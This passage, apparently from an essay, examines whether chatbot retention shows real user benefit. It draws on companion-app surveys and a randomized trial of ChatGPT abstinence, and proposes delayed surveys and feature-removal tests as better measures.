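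*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

### A year of use and two weeks without it

Four weeks may be too short to reveal slower changes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to still be using it, so the company would probably count them among its best customers. Yet people who remained heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being and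 spend less time with others in person.

These links were weak, and the survey can't show which came first because it measured later use, time with other people and later well-being at the same time. People who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

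Randomly assigning people to give up chatbots gives better evidence of their causal effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 such services.

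Those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and met more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Their working hours, mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

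An effect of 0.10 is small. The average person in the two-week group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect. Dropouts could have influenced the result, since 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the others. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group earned less than $6. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% fully complied.

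Still, the result shows that returning to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean being better off. These people had chosen to use ChatGPT every day, and they may have been right that it helped with their work. The researchers didn't measure the quality of that work. The users were less likely to notice that ChatGPT had replaced conversations with other people.

### Making retention more informative

Despite these problems, retention has advantages over ratings. Using a chatbot for a month shows more commitment than clicking a thumbs-up, because it takes time and often money, and users could switch at any visit. By then, they have also had time to discover some of its mistakes. Retention also counts people who never rate anything, which avoids the missing feedback that makes Agent Arena's scores uncertain. It is also hard to fake. A charming chatbot may win a vote after one conversation, but Kirk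 and colleagues found that much of the charm wore off within a month.

Retention tests are slow and expensive. Irvine and colleagues point out that a company must keep each group of users on the same chatbot for the whole period. If 10% of new users normally stay for 30 days, a test needs about 58,000 new users for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.5%.

Retention is stronger evidence of satisfaction when people can easily leave. A company could report it separately for people who also use another chatbot and for those whose employer provides only one. If a new version raises retention in the first group, those users probably find it better than an alternative. High retention in the second group may only mean that people still work for the same employer.

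Delayed surveys would help show whether users return because the assistant is useful or out of habit. A week or a month after a conversation, the company could ask users whether the advice worked and whether they were glad they spent the time. Suppose version A keeps 400 of 1,000 new users for a month and version B keeps 500. If 90% of A's remaining users are glad they stayed but only 60% of B's are, A has 360 satisfied users and B has 300, even though B has higher retention.

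Such a survey should include people who have left, who may be the most disappointed, and cover both versions at the same time, because users' standards can rise. Answers about behaviour also need checking against the logs. Two weeks after their trial, Zhao and colleagues found that participants who had abstained longer reported using AI less than the others did, but the usage records some participants shared showed no significant difference.

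Taking a product away from people is a direct test of whether they are better off with it. Asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up is less informative, because someone who can't stop using it might ask for as much as someone who benefits greatly. Zhao and colleagues required participants to accept $40 a week for giving up AI, which probably excluded the people who valued it most. A company could avoid excluding them by testing a single feature. For example, it could stop a companion app from delaying goodbyes for a random half of its users, then compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and satisfaction a month later.
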